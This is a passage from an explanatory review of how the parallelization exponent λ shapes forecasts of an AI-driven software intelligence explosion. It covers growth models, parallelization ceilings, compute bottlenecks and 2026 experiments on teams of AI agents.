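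The dispute is mainly about how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much improvements in AI capability help with finding them. Davidson and Houlden's estimate was 4 before their last three adjustments, which were for fixed experiment compute, fixed hardware and worsening returns. Without those three adjustments, their estimate would agree with Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure, with λ unchanged.

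Davidson and Houlden's forecast and AI 2027's are closer than their values of r suggest. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that AI 2027's median forecast has about ten years of AI progress happening in 13 months, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress. AI 2027 relies less on r than their model does, because it starts from estimates of how long humans would need to reach each milestone.

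### Growth models from 2026

Later models mostly do not include a separate value for λ. Cunningham and colleagues combine it with β into a single "return to R&D", which equals λ/β when both are constant. They set this return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

Their test for self-sustaining acceleration also applies before AI does all the research. It multiplies the return to R&D by two other elasticities, which measure how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms and how strongly research effort responds to better capabilities. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more compute or people.

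They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on different benchmarks on one scale. With the return to R&D at 1, each additional point on the index would have to make research 15% more productive. The actual figure since early 2025 has been at most about 9%, based on Anthropic staff's reports that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the reports are probably too high, but that the gain per point is increasing.

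This shortfall is sensitive to the return to R&D. If the return were 1.8 instead of 1, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would make the return about 2.1. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that as research effort would lower the return.

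Measuring the return this way also assumes that software progress has settled at the rate its inputs can sustain. If research effort has recently started growing faster, progress may not have caught up, which would make the measured ratio too low. λ matters here even though it drops out of the ratio. With Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25 and software doubling every three months, half of the gap between the current and sustainable rates closes in a year. If λ and β were both half as large, closing half the gap would take two years.

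Tadepalli keeps λ in the equations but objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable units of labor. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An exponent below 1 only raises the number of students required.

His alternative divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. AI can improve in efficiency, by doing more work per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, or in capability, by performing a larger share of the tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, humans doing the remaining tasks hold research back, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

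Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. λ multiplies both, so lowering it by 7% with β unchanged would push the efficiency return below 1 and rule out sustained acceleration. But he estimates the returns from observed growth rates, which determine λ only in combination with β. In his simulations, both returns are above 1 in 49% of cases. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and λ is not one of the inputs. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it tests only whether AI labor can replace human labor.

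He compares his figure for efficiency with other estimates of r, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from 2025:

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, adjusted |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
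| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

Only the higher of Ho and Whitfill's two ranges lies entirely above 1. None of the ranges lies entirely below it.

Acceleration may still be possible with an r below 1 once the rest of the economy responds. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another and an economy that funds more research as it grows. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops outweigh diminishing returns. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplified version, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.8 would lead to explosive growth if the economic loops added more than 0.2.

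These loops take longer because companies have to earn money and build chips. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years.

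## Does one fixed exponent hold for very large numbers of copies?

A fixed λ above zero would imply that a company with enough copies can do any amount of research in any length of time. Suppose 1,000 human researchers need a year to finish some piece of work. Finishing it in ten minutes means going about 52,600 times as fast. Under the formula, this would take 5.5 billion copies if λ is 0.7, or 2.8 trillion if λ is 0.5. In reality, no number of copies could finish that quickly, because some of the year's experiments have to wait for the results of others.

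No company will soon have the chips to run 2.8 trillion copies, but in models of a software intelligence explosion, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of copies. A company that starts with a million copies reaches 2.8 trillion after 21 or 22 doublings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that standard growth models treat diminishing returns as scale-free, so in those models diminishing returns alone never stop technology from advancing.

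A fixed exponent is easier to defend when the extra copies stand for improvements in AI ability than when they are literal copies. Some models, including Davidson and Houlden's, count improvements in ability as extra copies. By the time such a model reaches trillions of "copies", most of them stand for greater ability, and returns to ability may not run out in the same way as returns to literal copies.

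### An exponent that falls as the workforce grows

One remedy is to lower the exponent as the number of researchers rises. Ryan Greenblatt does this in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
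| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Each company gets a total of 10 million chip-years of computing. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 copies work 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year.

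Greenblatt aims the comparison at people who doubt that automation would speed up research much. Most of them would probably expect SlowCorp to do far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. AutomatedCorp has roughly the same advantages over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, so it should be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who rejects this has to explain why the returns to more and better labor would drop off just above the level of today's companies.

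Greenblatt allows for losses from parallel work by making the second increase in staff ten times as large as the first. Staff increases fivefold from SlowCorp (800) to NormalCorp (4,000), then 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp (200,000). If the exponent is 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, output rises 3.1-fold (5^0.7) and then 3.2-fold (50^0.3), and the average exponent over the whole range is 0.42. Greenblatt picked these numbers to make the two increases in output about equal and describes the allowance as fairly aggressive, but did not estimate either exponent from data.

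The main objection in the comments is that SlowCorp would struggle for a reason that doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp. AI companies have built their methods around today's ratio of researchers to chips. A researcher who suddenly had 625,000 chips for a week would hardly know what to do with them, and couldn't finish a normal training run in that time. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints would have automated its routine tuning and made its training runs parallel enough to finish in a day. The commenter thought this better-adapted SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but had no idea by how much.

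Greenblatt's post contains a reply to part of this, which is that the current ratio isn't special because the computing power AI researchers use had grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. The commenter answered that this growth took years and the field adapted as it went. That seems right, and it weakens the inference from SlowCorp's troubles to a tenfold gain for AutomatedCorp. But it is no reason to expect AutomatedCorp to do badly, and the commenter agreed that AutomatedCorp would have plenty of working time to adapt its methods.

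Greenblatt also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have less talented researchers. If they ran the same thought experiment with human researchers as AutomatedCorp, they would be wrong to assume that better labor stops helping just above their own level. This argument is stronger for speed and talent than for numbers, because the difficulty of coordinating 200,000 researchers depends on how many there are, not on how they compare with an earlier workforce.

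Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 makes extremely fast research much harder, but not impossible. Doing a year's work in ten minutes would now take almost 10^18 copies. Output has a limit only if the exponent keeps falling towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the exponent averages 0.7 over the first tenfold increase in copies and then halves with every further tenfold increase. Output can then never rise more than 25-fold. If the exponent instead falls to a half of 0.7, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, it still approaches zero, but too slowly to limit output.

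Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes an exponent that falls quickly enough. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N equal workers divide the rest perfectly, then:

**speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)**

With s at 5%, 100 workers are 17 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast. The marginal exponent starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.16 by the hundredth worker. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI, with the novel part of a task as the serial share. It also mentions the usual counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is that people with more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. An AI company could likewise use extra copies to pursue more improvements at once, which helps as long as the improvements don't depend on one another.

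### Trammell's parallelization ceiling

Trammell adds the limit to the growth model. In his version, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. This technology includes anything that helps divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's agent teams. At any moment, the available tools set a parallelization ceiling, and copies beyond it add nothing.

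Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and to choose well they need the results of earlier ones. A company could not get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Just storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

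Trammell's report describes the ceiling in words. A simple way to write it in the notation of Jones's equation is:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × min(S, P)^λ**

S is the number of copies, P is the parallelization ceiling, and min(S, P) is the smaller of the two. When S is below P, this is the conventional model.

What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the ceiling by c%. On fixed compute, it also raises the number of copies by 1%, so if c is below 1, the copies eventually hit the ceiling. From then on, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(cλ−β). Recall that r is λ divided by β, and that progress accelerates in the conventional model if r is above 1. Trammell's three cases then become:

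- **Conventional result:** the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of copies (c is 1 or more). Progress accelerates if r is above 1, as before.
- **Slower explosion:** the ceiling rises more slowly than the number of copies, but fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research (c is between 1/r and 1). Progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- **No explosion:** the ceiling rises only fast enough to keep growth steady (c equals 1/r). Automation can raise the growth rate, but growth then stays exponential. If the ceiling rises more slowly still, growth slows down.

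Trammell states the condition for a slower explosion as a ceiling that rises faster than the technological frontier. This is equivalent if one measures technology so that steady progress requires research to grow at the same rate as technology.

The next table uses the λ of 0.6 and β of 0.5 from the earlier example, which give an r of 1.2. It assumes the copies have already reached the ceiling.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | c | Change in the growth rate of software | Case |
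|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | +7% | Conventional result |
| 1.87 times | 0.9 | +3% | Slower explosion |
| 1.78 times | 0.83 | 0% | No explosion, steady growth |
| 1.41 times | 0.5 | −13% | No explosion, slowing growth |

If r is 1.2, a ceiling that rises by a factor of 1.7 with every doubling of software rises too slowly to sustain acceleration. If r is 4, the value in AI 2027's forecast, the ceiling would need to rise by a factor of only a little more than 1.19. A ceiling therefore threatens forecasts much more when software barely passes the threshold for acceleration. If r is below 1, there is no explosion with or without a ceiling.

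Historical growth rates can be used to estimate r, but not c. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, which would mean the ceiling had little effect on the data.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches something like the third case from a different limit, a minimum time for one generation of AI to produce the next. As AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential, which is "no explosion" in this sense but could still be extremely fast. For example, if each generation doubled software efficiency and took at least a week, efficiency could double up to 52 times a year.

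### Replies to the ceiling

Trammell expects that the ceiling could jump when research passes from people to machines. New copies can start with the same training and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. If the ceiling rose 1,000-fold while the workforce stayed the same, and c were 0.5, software would have to double 20 times before the copies reached the ceiling. At one doubling every six months, that would take ten years, and software might hit other limits first.

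But the workforce jumps at the same moment. If 200,000 copies replace 1,000 people who were already at the ceiling, a 1,000-fold jump in the ceiling leaves only a fivefold margin, and with c at 0.5 the copies use it up in four or five doublings. A one-time jump in the ceiling therefore gives a company a delay, long or short, but does not change which of the three cases applies afterwards.

Smarter copies are a more serious challenge to the ceiling, because it limits only how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell accepts that AI systems could improve their research taste much faster than people can, and in the AI Futures Model, better taste can accelerate progress without any gain from more copies. A ceiling would then matter mainly early in takeoff, when most of the extra research comes from having more copies.

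Faster chips would also help, because they shorten computations whose steps must run one after another, which adding more chips can't do. Copies that think 50 times as fast as people get more than eight hours of thinking done in ten minutes. But their training runs take as long as before unless the chips running them get faster too. One reader who found Trammell's argument largely convincing expected future AI systems to share memories and complex ideas almost instantly. The reader thought this would solve most of the coordination problem and leave the length of experiments as the main limit. The same reader pointed out that robots building more robots could still make the economy grow explosively, since that doesn't depend on speeding up research.

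Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more pessimistic. He argues that in experiments so far, extra agents help a lot with solving many problems quickly, but their contribution to solving harder problems shrinks fast and may stop altogether. When he extends the measured curves to a billion agents, the gains are orders of magnitude below those in takeoff models. However, he compares against measured results only up to 100 agents. Beyond that he is extrapolating, as are the models he criticizes, and he expects to revise his view as new evidence comes in.

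### From 1,000 to 1 million copies

The fixed exponent, the falling exponent and the ceiling can give the same results for companies of today's size but very different forecasts for larger numbers of copies. In the next table, all three have an exponent of 0.7 up to 4,000 copies. The falling exponent then drops to 0.3, as in Greenblatt's example. The ceiling is set arbitrarily at 10,000 copies and stays there because the table holds technology fixed.

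| Copies | Fixed exponent (0.7) | Falling exponent (0.7, then 0.3) | Ceiling at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | 14 | 5 |

If 1,000 copies would take ten years to complete some body of research, a million would take about a month with the fixed exponent, nearly nine months with the falling exponent, and two years with the ceiling. Even a perfect estimate of λ from companies with up to 4,000 researchers could not show which of these is right.

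Where the ceiling sits matters as much as whether it exists. With a ceiling at 100,000 copies, a million copies would produce 25 times as much research as 1,000, compared with 14 times under the falling exponent. The falling exponent would not reach 25 times until about 7 million copies.

A forecaster could reproduce any single result in the table with a fixed exponent. For the jump from 1,000 to a million copies, an exponent of 0.38 matches the falling version and 0.23 matches the ceiling. A low fixed exponent may therefore be a reasonable shortcut when the number of copies is known. But an exponent of 0.23 would predict that going from 1,000 to 4,000 copies speeds up research by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.6.

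Assuming a fixed exponent would also lead a company to misallocate its chips. If the exponent stays at 0.23, doubling a workforce of a million copies still adds 17% to output. But if output has already reached a ceiling, doubling the workforce adds nothing, and the company should use the chips for experiments or to run fewer copies at higher speed. The company in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does something similar in late 2027, when it devotes only 6% of its compute to running copies.

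### What the exponent applies to

Even the right value of λ is misleading in the wrong part of a model. The AI Futures Model applies its exponent to coding labor and only afterwards combines that labor with experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labor and compute first and apply the exponent to the result:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ**

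K is experiment compute, L is research labor, and F combines them into a single amount of research effort. Doubling both doubles F. In this equation, λ covers overlap between experiments as well as between researchers. Tadepalli also applies λ to total research output, and Cunningham and colleagues use a single measure of research effort that includes human researchers, AI researchers and experiments.

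The next table compares how much faster research goes with a λ of 0.6 in each of three different places. Where compute matters, it has the same weight as labor, so F = K^0.5 × L^0.5.

| What the 0.6 applies to | 100 times as many copies | Copies 100 times as fast | 100 times as many copies and 100 times the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies, with compute left out | 16 | 100 | 16 |
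| Number of copies, before combining with compute | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Labor and compute combined | 4 | 4 | 16 |

With the same exponent of 0.6, making copies 100 times as fast can multiply research output by anywhere from 4 to 100. When a company adds only copies, the result is 4 whether the exponent applies before or after labor is combined with compute. The two versions give different results once the company also buys more chips for experiments.

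An exponent borrowed from another field applies to whatever the original study counted as input. The patent studies used total research spending, so their exponents apply to labor and compute combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a similar split for research in general, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labor, taken from labor's share of research spending. With the paper's λ of 0.75, 100 times as much cognitive labor makes research 11 times as fast if physical inputs stay the same, and 32 times as fast if physical inputs also grow 100 times.

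A shortage of compute can be mistaken for a loss from parallel work. Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.1. This is not an estimate of λ, because the number of experiments depends heavily on how many chips are available for them, and counting experiments misses any improvement in their quality.

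A shortage of compute can also cap the speed of research, even if λ is fixed. Whether it does depends on how well labor can substitute for compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table above assumes that σ is 1. If σ is below 1, extra labor eventually stops helping. With a σ of 0.5, for example, unlimited labor on fixed compute can only double F, so with λ at 0.6 research goes at most 1.5 times as fast.

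Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an intelligence explosion on fixed compute also depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β, as in the simplest model.
- If σ is 1, λ times labor's weight has to be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and equal weights, progress accelerates only if σ is above 1.

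Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted compute directly, σ was 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

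The estimates rest on 27 observations and a lot of guesswork. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. If this ratio stayed constant, its level would not affect σ, but a change over time could distort both results.

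A σ below 1 might not prevent an explosion if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that falls as fast as the compute needed to run each copy, K and L effectively grow together, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ is larger than β. This argument fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest training run, because better software raises the effective compute for experiments and for the largest run by the same factor, so the number of such experiments stays the same.

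A company could get around that by aiming for a smaller model. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant suggested that AutomatedCorp could develop its methods for training runs about 1,000 times smaller, though it would lose a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If its research were ten times as fast, it would make up that loss in about five months.

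## Do AI copies work in parallel better or worse than people?

AI copies avoid several problems that hold back large human teams, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. In experiments from 2026, small groups of AI agents (copies that carry out long tasks on their own) usually got further when they shared their results. Returns fell quickly beyond about ten agents, and single teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64. These experiments constrain λ only loosely because their conditions were very different from those in takeoff models.

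### Faster onboarding and communication

Copies need no onboarding, since a new one can start with everything an existing one knows. Trammell also points out that copies will presumably not leave to found competitors. In some growth models, their staying would speed up technological development. A rival company often has to repeat work its founders did in their old jobs, and the two companies then hide their results from each other.

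Easier communication would also weaken Brooks's argument against large software teams. If copies could keep each other informed with a hundredth of the effort assumed in the earlier example, output would still peak, but at about 5,000 copies instead of 50.

Copies that can share information quickly may still fail to share the right information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these combined favored the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

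### The same blind spots

Trammell considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation. He argues that a hundred copies, each as smart as Einstein, could have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

Anthropic found many examples of agents behaving alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, each agent in a large group had to make something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

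Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that lost diversity multiplies the research speed of superhuman AI researchers by between 0.25 and 0.95, though in their text they put the lower end at 0.28 and call the range a wild guess. For superhuman coders, they guessed 0.8 to 1, partly because the coders could still ask human colleagues for a fresh view. In the forecast, having 30 times as many researchers triples research speed. A diversity factor of 0.5 would cut that gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, and the exponent from 0.32 to 0.12.

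But duplicated ideas do not always mean a low exponent. Suppose the branch names had been research ideas and the other 12 agents had each chosen a different one, so that 30 agents produced 13 ideas. If 60% of agents always choose the most obvious idea and the rest always find new ones, 300 agents would produce 121 ideas, an exponent of 0.97. If the model can only think of 15 ideas, all equally likely, 30 agents would also produce about 13, but 300 agents could add only two more, an exponent of 0.06. Both cases yield about the same number of ideas with 30 agents, so distinguishing them would require an experiment with more agents.

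Some evidence suggests that AI agents already run short of ideas. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve language models after their initial training, using about $12,000 of computing. Once the system had removed the practical obstacles to running experiments, the clearest remaining limit was the lack of diversity in the agents' ideas.

Trammell replies that developers can train copies to differ. Neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains, so he expects that AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones. A developer could also give copies different instructions or mix models from several companies. Different instructions add almost nothing to the cost of running the copies, but fully separate models add more, because copies on the same chip could no longer share each read of a single model's weights from memory.

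### Why the best of many attempts is not a team

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same task, let them work alone and keep the best result. This is called best-of-N sampling. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, model the result as:

**expected best score = μ + σ × a_N**

Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ is the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a_N is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Going from 10 attempts to 100 therefore adds about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 200 adds only about a quarter of one.

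Best-of-N sampling keeps only the best result, so it measures something narrower than collaborative research. Suppose ten agents each find a different way to make training 10% faster, and the improvements compound. A team that combines them makes training 2.6 times as fast, while the best single attempt makes it only 10% faster. Independent agents also repeat each other's failed experiments. Best-of-N sampling will therefore usually understate λ for a team, unless communication leads the whole team to settle on a poor idea.

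Many large tests of AI research use only separate attempts. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, for example, covers 153 runs by 18 models, with each run lasting up to eight days on eight H200 chips. Such data can show how the best result improves with more attempts, but not what the agents would have achieved by working together.

### Up to eight agents

Four studies from 2026 compare different numbers of agents in enough detail to provide some evidence about λ. One is Wang and colleagues' study. The others are *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues), *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues), and *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues).

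| Study | Tasks | Models | Agents | Limit | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | Coding projects with 20 parts | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 | 1–5 | Until finished | Teams, with parts assigned in advance |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 30 machine learning contests | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1–8 | 72 hours, one H200 chip per agent | Shared pool of solutions, or none |
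| Tan and colleagues | Four optimization tasks, including language model training | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 or 4 | Same total cost for each setup | Access to each other's solutions, or none |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 tasks, from chip programming to formal proofs | Mainly Qwen3.8-27B | 1–100 | 12 hours per agent (6 on one task) | Shared forum, or none |

The coding projects give the most direct estimate, because Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how long each team took to finish the same work. They varied how many parts of a project had to wait for others, and compared the teams' speedups with the limits set by Amdahl's law. For five agents, the limit is 3.6 times when 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times at 50% and 1.2 times at 20%. These limits correspond to average exponents of 0.79, 0.32 and 0.11. Even on the most parallel projects, the teams fell short of the limit on average,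 though Claude's shortfall was not statistically significant. The same models can therefore have a high or a low λ, depending on how much of the work can run in parallel.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how well their agents would have ranked against the human entrants in past contests on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. A rank of 60 means beating about 60% of entrants:

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
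|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, sharing solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, sharing solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, working separately | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents reached in three hours what one agent reached in 24. Four times the agents were eight times as fast, so the implied λ is about 1.5. Going from four agents to eight gives a much lower exponent, about 0.6 after three hours and 0.2 after 24, with no gain after 72. Sharing made a big difference over longer periods. Eight agents working separately had an exponent of about 0.9 at first, but after 72 hours they were barely ahead of a single agent.

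An exponent above 1 should not be taken literally. One agent could do the work of four agents in sequence, so it should never need more than four times as long. The errors in these rankings, mostly three to five points, are large enough that the true exponent could be 1. The lone agent may also have used its time badly. Each additional agent came with its own chip, so these exponents reflect the combined effect of adding labor and experiment compute.

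Tan and colleagues found clear signs that lone agents waste time. They compared one agent with four separate agents that each had a quarter of its budget. If time is proportional to cost and λ is 1, the two setups should do equally well. The four agents matched the single agent at training a small language model and beat it on the other three tasks. But progress slowed in most of these runs, and two setups that have both stopped improving can perform equally well whatever λ is.

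Agents made smaller changes and reasoned less as their records of past attempts grew. Tan and colleagues tried deleting everything except the best solution and starting again. On a programming contest problem, a single agent's score improved by 4.5% with this restart and 1.6% without it. A team of four agents that could see each other's solutions improved by 9.2% with the restart and 1.4% without it. The shared logs that should help copies coordinate can therefore also slow their progress.

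λ compares having more copies with having faster ones, and these experiments use a longer run as a substitute for a faster agent. When agents make poor use of extra time, extra copies look better than they are. On one of Wang and colleagues' machine learning tasks, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 between its sixth and twelfth hours. Two agents working for six hours each reached about 57.5, whether or not they communicated. Agents that are better at long projects would probably make the measured λ fall, even if they were just as good at teamwork.

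### Teams of ten and teams of 100

Wang and colleagues' experiments are the largest of the four, with about 95,000 hours of agent work. They compared separate agents with teams of ten that shared a forum, and kept the best result in each case. Teams did 10% better on average with ten agents in total and 27% better with 100. On one chip-programming task, the average team of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents.

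Most of the scores have no clear relation to the amount of research done, but one task has a natural unit. The agents had to speed up an image-recognition network, starting from a standard version:

| Total agents | Speedup, best separate agent | Speedup, best team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | – |
| 10 | 5.7 times | 6.7 times |
| 100 | 6.3 times | 8.3 times |

The implied λ depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. If each percentage gain is as hard as the last (β = 0), the average λ from 1 to 10 agents is 0.13 for separate agents and 0.17 for a team. If β is 1, these rise to 0.26 and 0.35. For either value of β, λ from 10 to 100 agents is at most 0.06 for separate agents and 0.11 for teams. The 100-agent group consists of ten teams that never communicate, so it gains only from having more attempts. The hardware also limits how fast the network can run, which would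 make the estimate of λ too low.

Wang and colleagues tested teams of AI agents on four tasks, and scores fell on all four when a team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8–30%, and on two tasks the single team did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately. Agents tended to copy each other. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly but can end the search for better ones.

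Each task had only one or two runs with 100 agents, and their forum was so crowded that its index listed only unread posts and the newest 100. A better forum might have prevented the decline. But on three tasks, teams in which a manager agent assigned all the work did worse than separate agents, because the others had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

Communication helped less with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams were consistently ahead on three of eight tasks, tied on three, and had no lasting advantage on the other two. On tasks the model found easy, a single agent already did well, so a team could add little.

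### Work that agents can and cannot divide

Searching for security flaws is easier to divide than most research, because one agent's miss does not spoil another's work. Anthropic had 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, using a shared forum. This team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The team used a third as many tokens per flaw, but about half the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, they were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which suggests that many were left to find and that duplication was not yet much of a problem.

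Building a single large program is much harder to divide. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a fantasy game. With the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. At 80 agents, each model's group proposed around 900 changes and completed few of them. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, so the experiment gives no value for λ. But it shows how much coordination can change from one model generation to the next, so an exponent measured today may soon be out of date.

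Teams can also need fewer experiments than a single agent. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents organized themselves into three teams to improve the training of a small language model and reached a given score after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. *AutoScientists* attributes the difference to the teams pursuing several research directions at once. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents that each controlled a robot found good ways to train it much sooner when more agent-robot pairs worked in parallel, though they left the robots and computer chips idle part of the time.

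Running experiments in parallel can also go wrong when a single agent manages them. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that started three training runs at once, saw empty logs and canceled all three after 52 minutes. It did worse than when it ran them one at a time.

An exponent calculated from test scores can also look plausible but be misleading. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a group of Claude agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test, using 3.75 times as many tokens. Treating the increase in tokens as an equal increase in copies gives an exponent of 0.49, close to the AI Futures Model's 0.5. But a 90% higher score does not mean 90% more research, and the number of tokens per agent may have differed between the group and the single agent.

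### Eight times the code

Kwa estimates that eight times as much code per person made each Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. The gain is smaller than eightfold mainly because researchers do things besides coding, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The exponent of 0.44 implied by these figures is therefore not a parallelization exponent either.

The earlier figure of 2.8 is based on the assumption that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If coding took 30% of the time, the figure would be 1.9, and if it took 70%, the figure would be 4.3. The calculation doesn't include the number of copies, so the result would be the same if one very fast AI system wrote all the code.

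Kwa's estimate depends more on what the additional code is worth than on how easily code can replace other work. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be needlessly long. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Also correcting for this would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2. One of Kwa's colleagues thought he had read too much into a single measure, since some of the new code may be nearly worthless.

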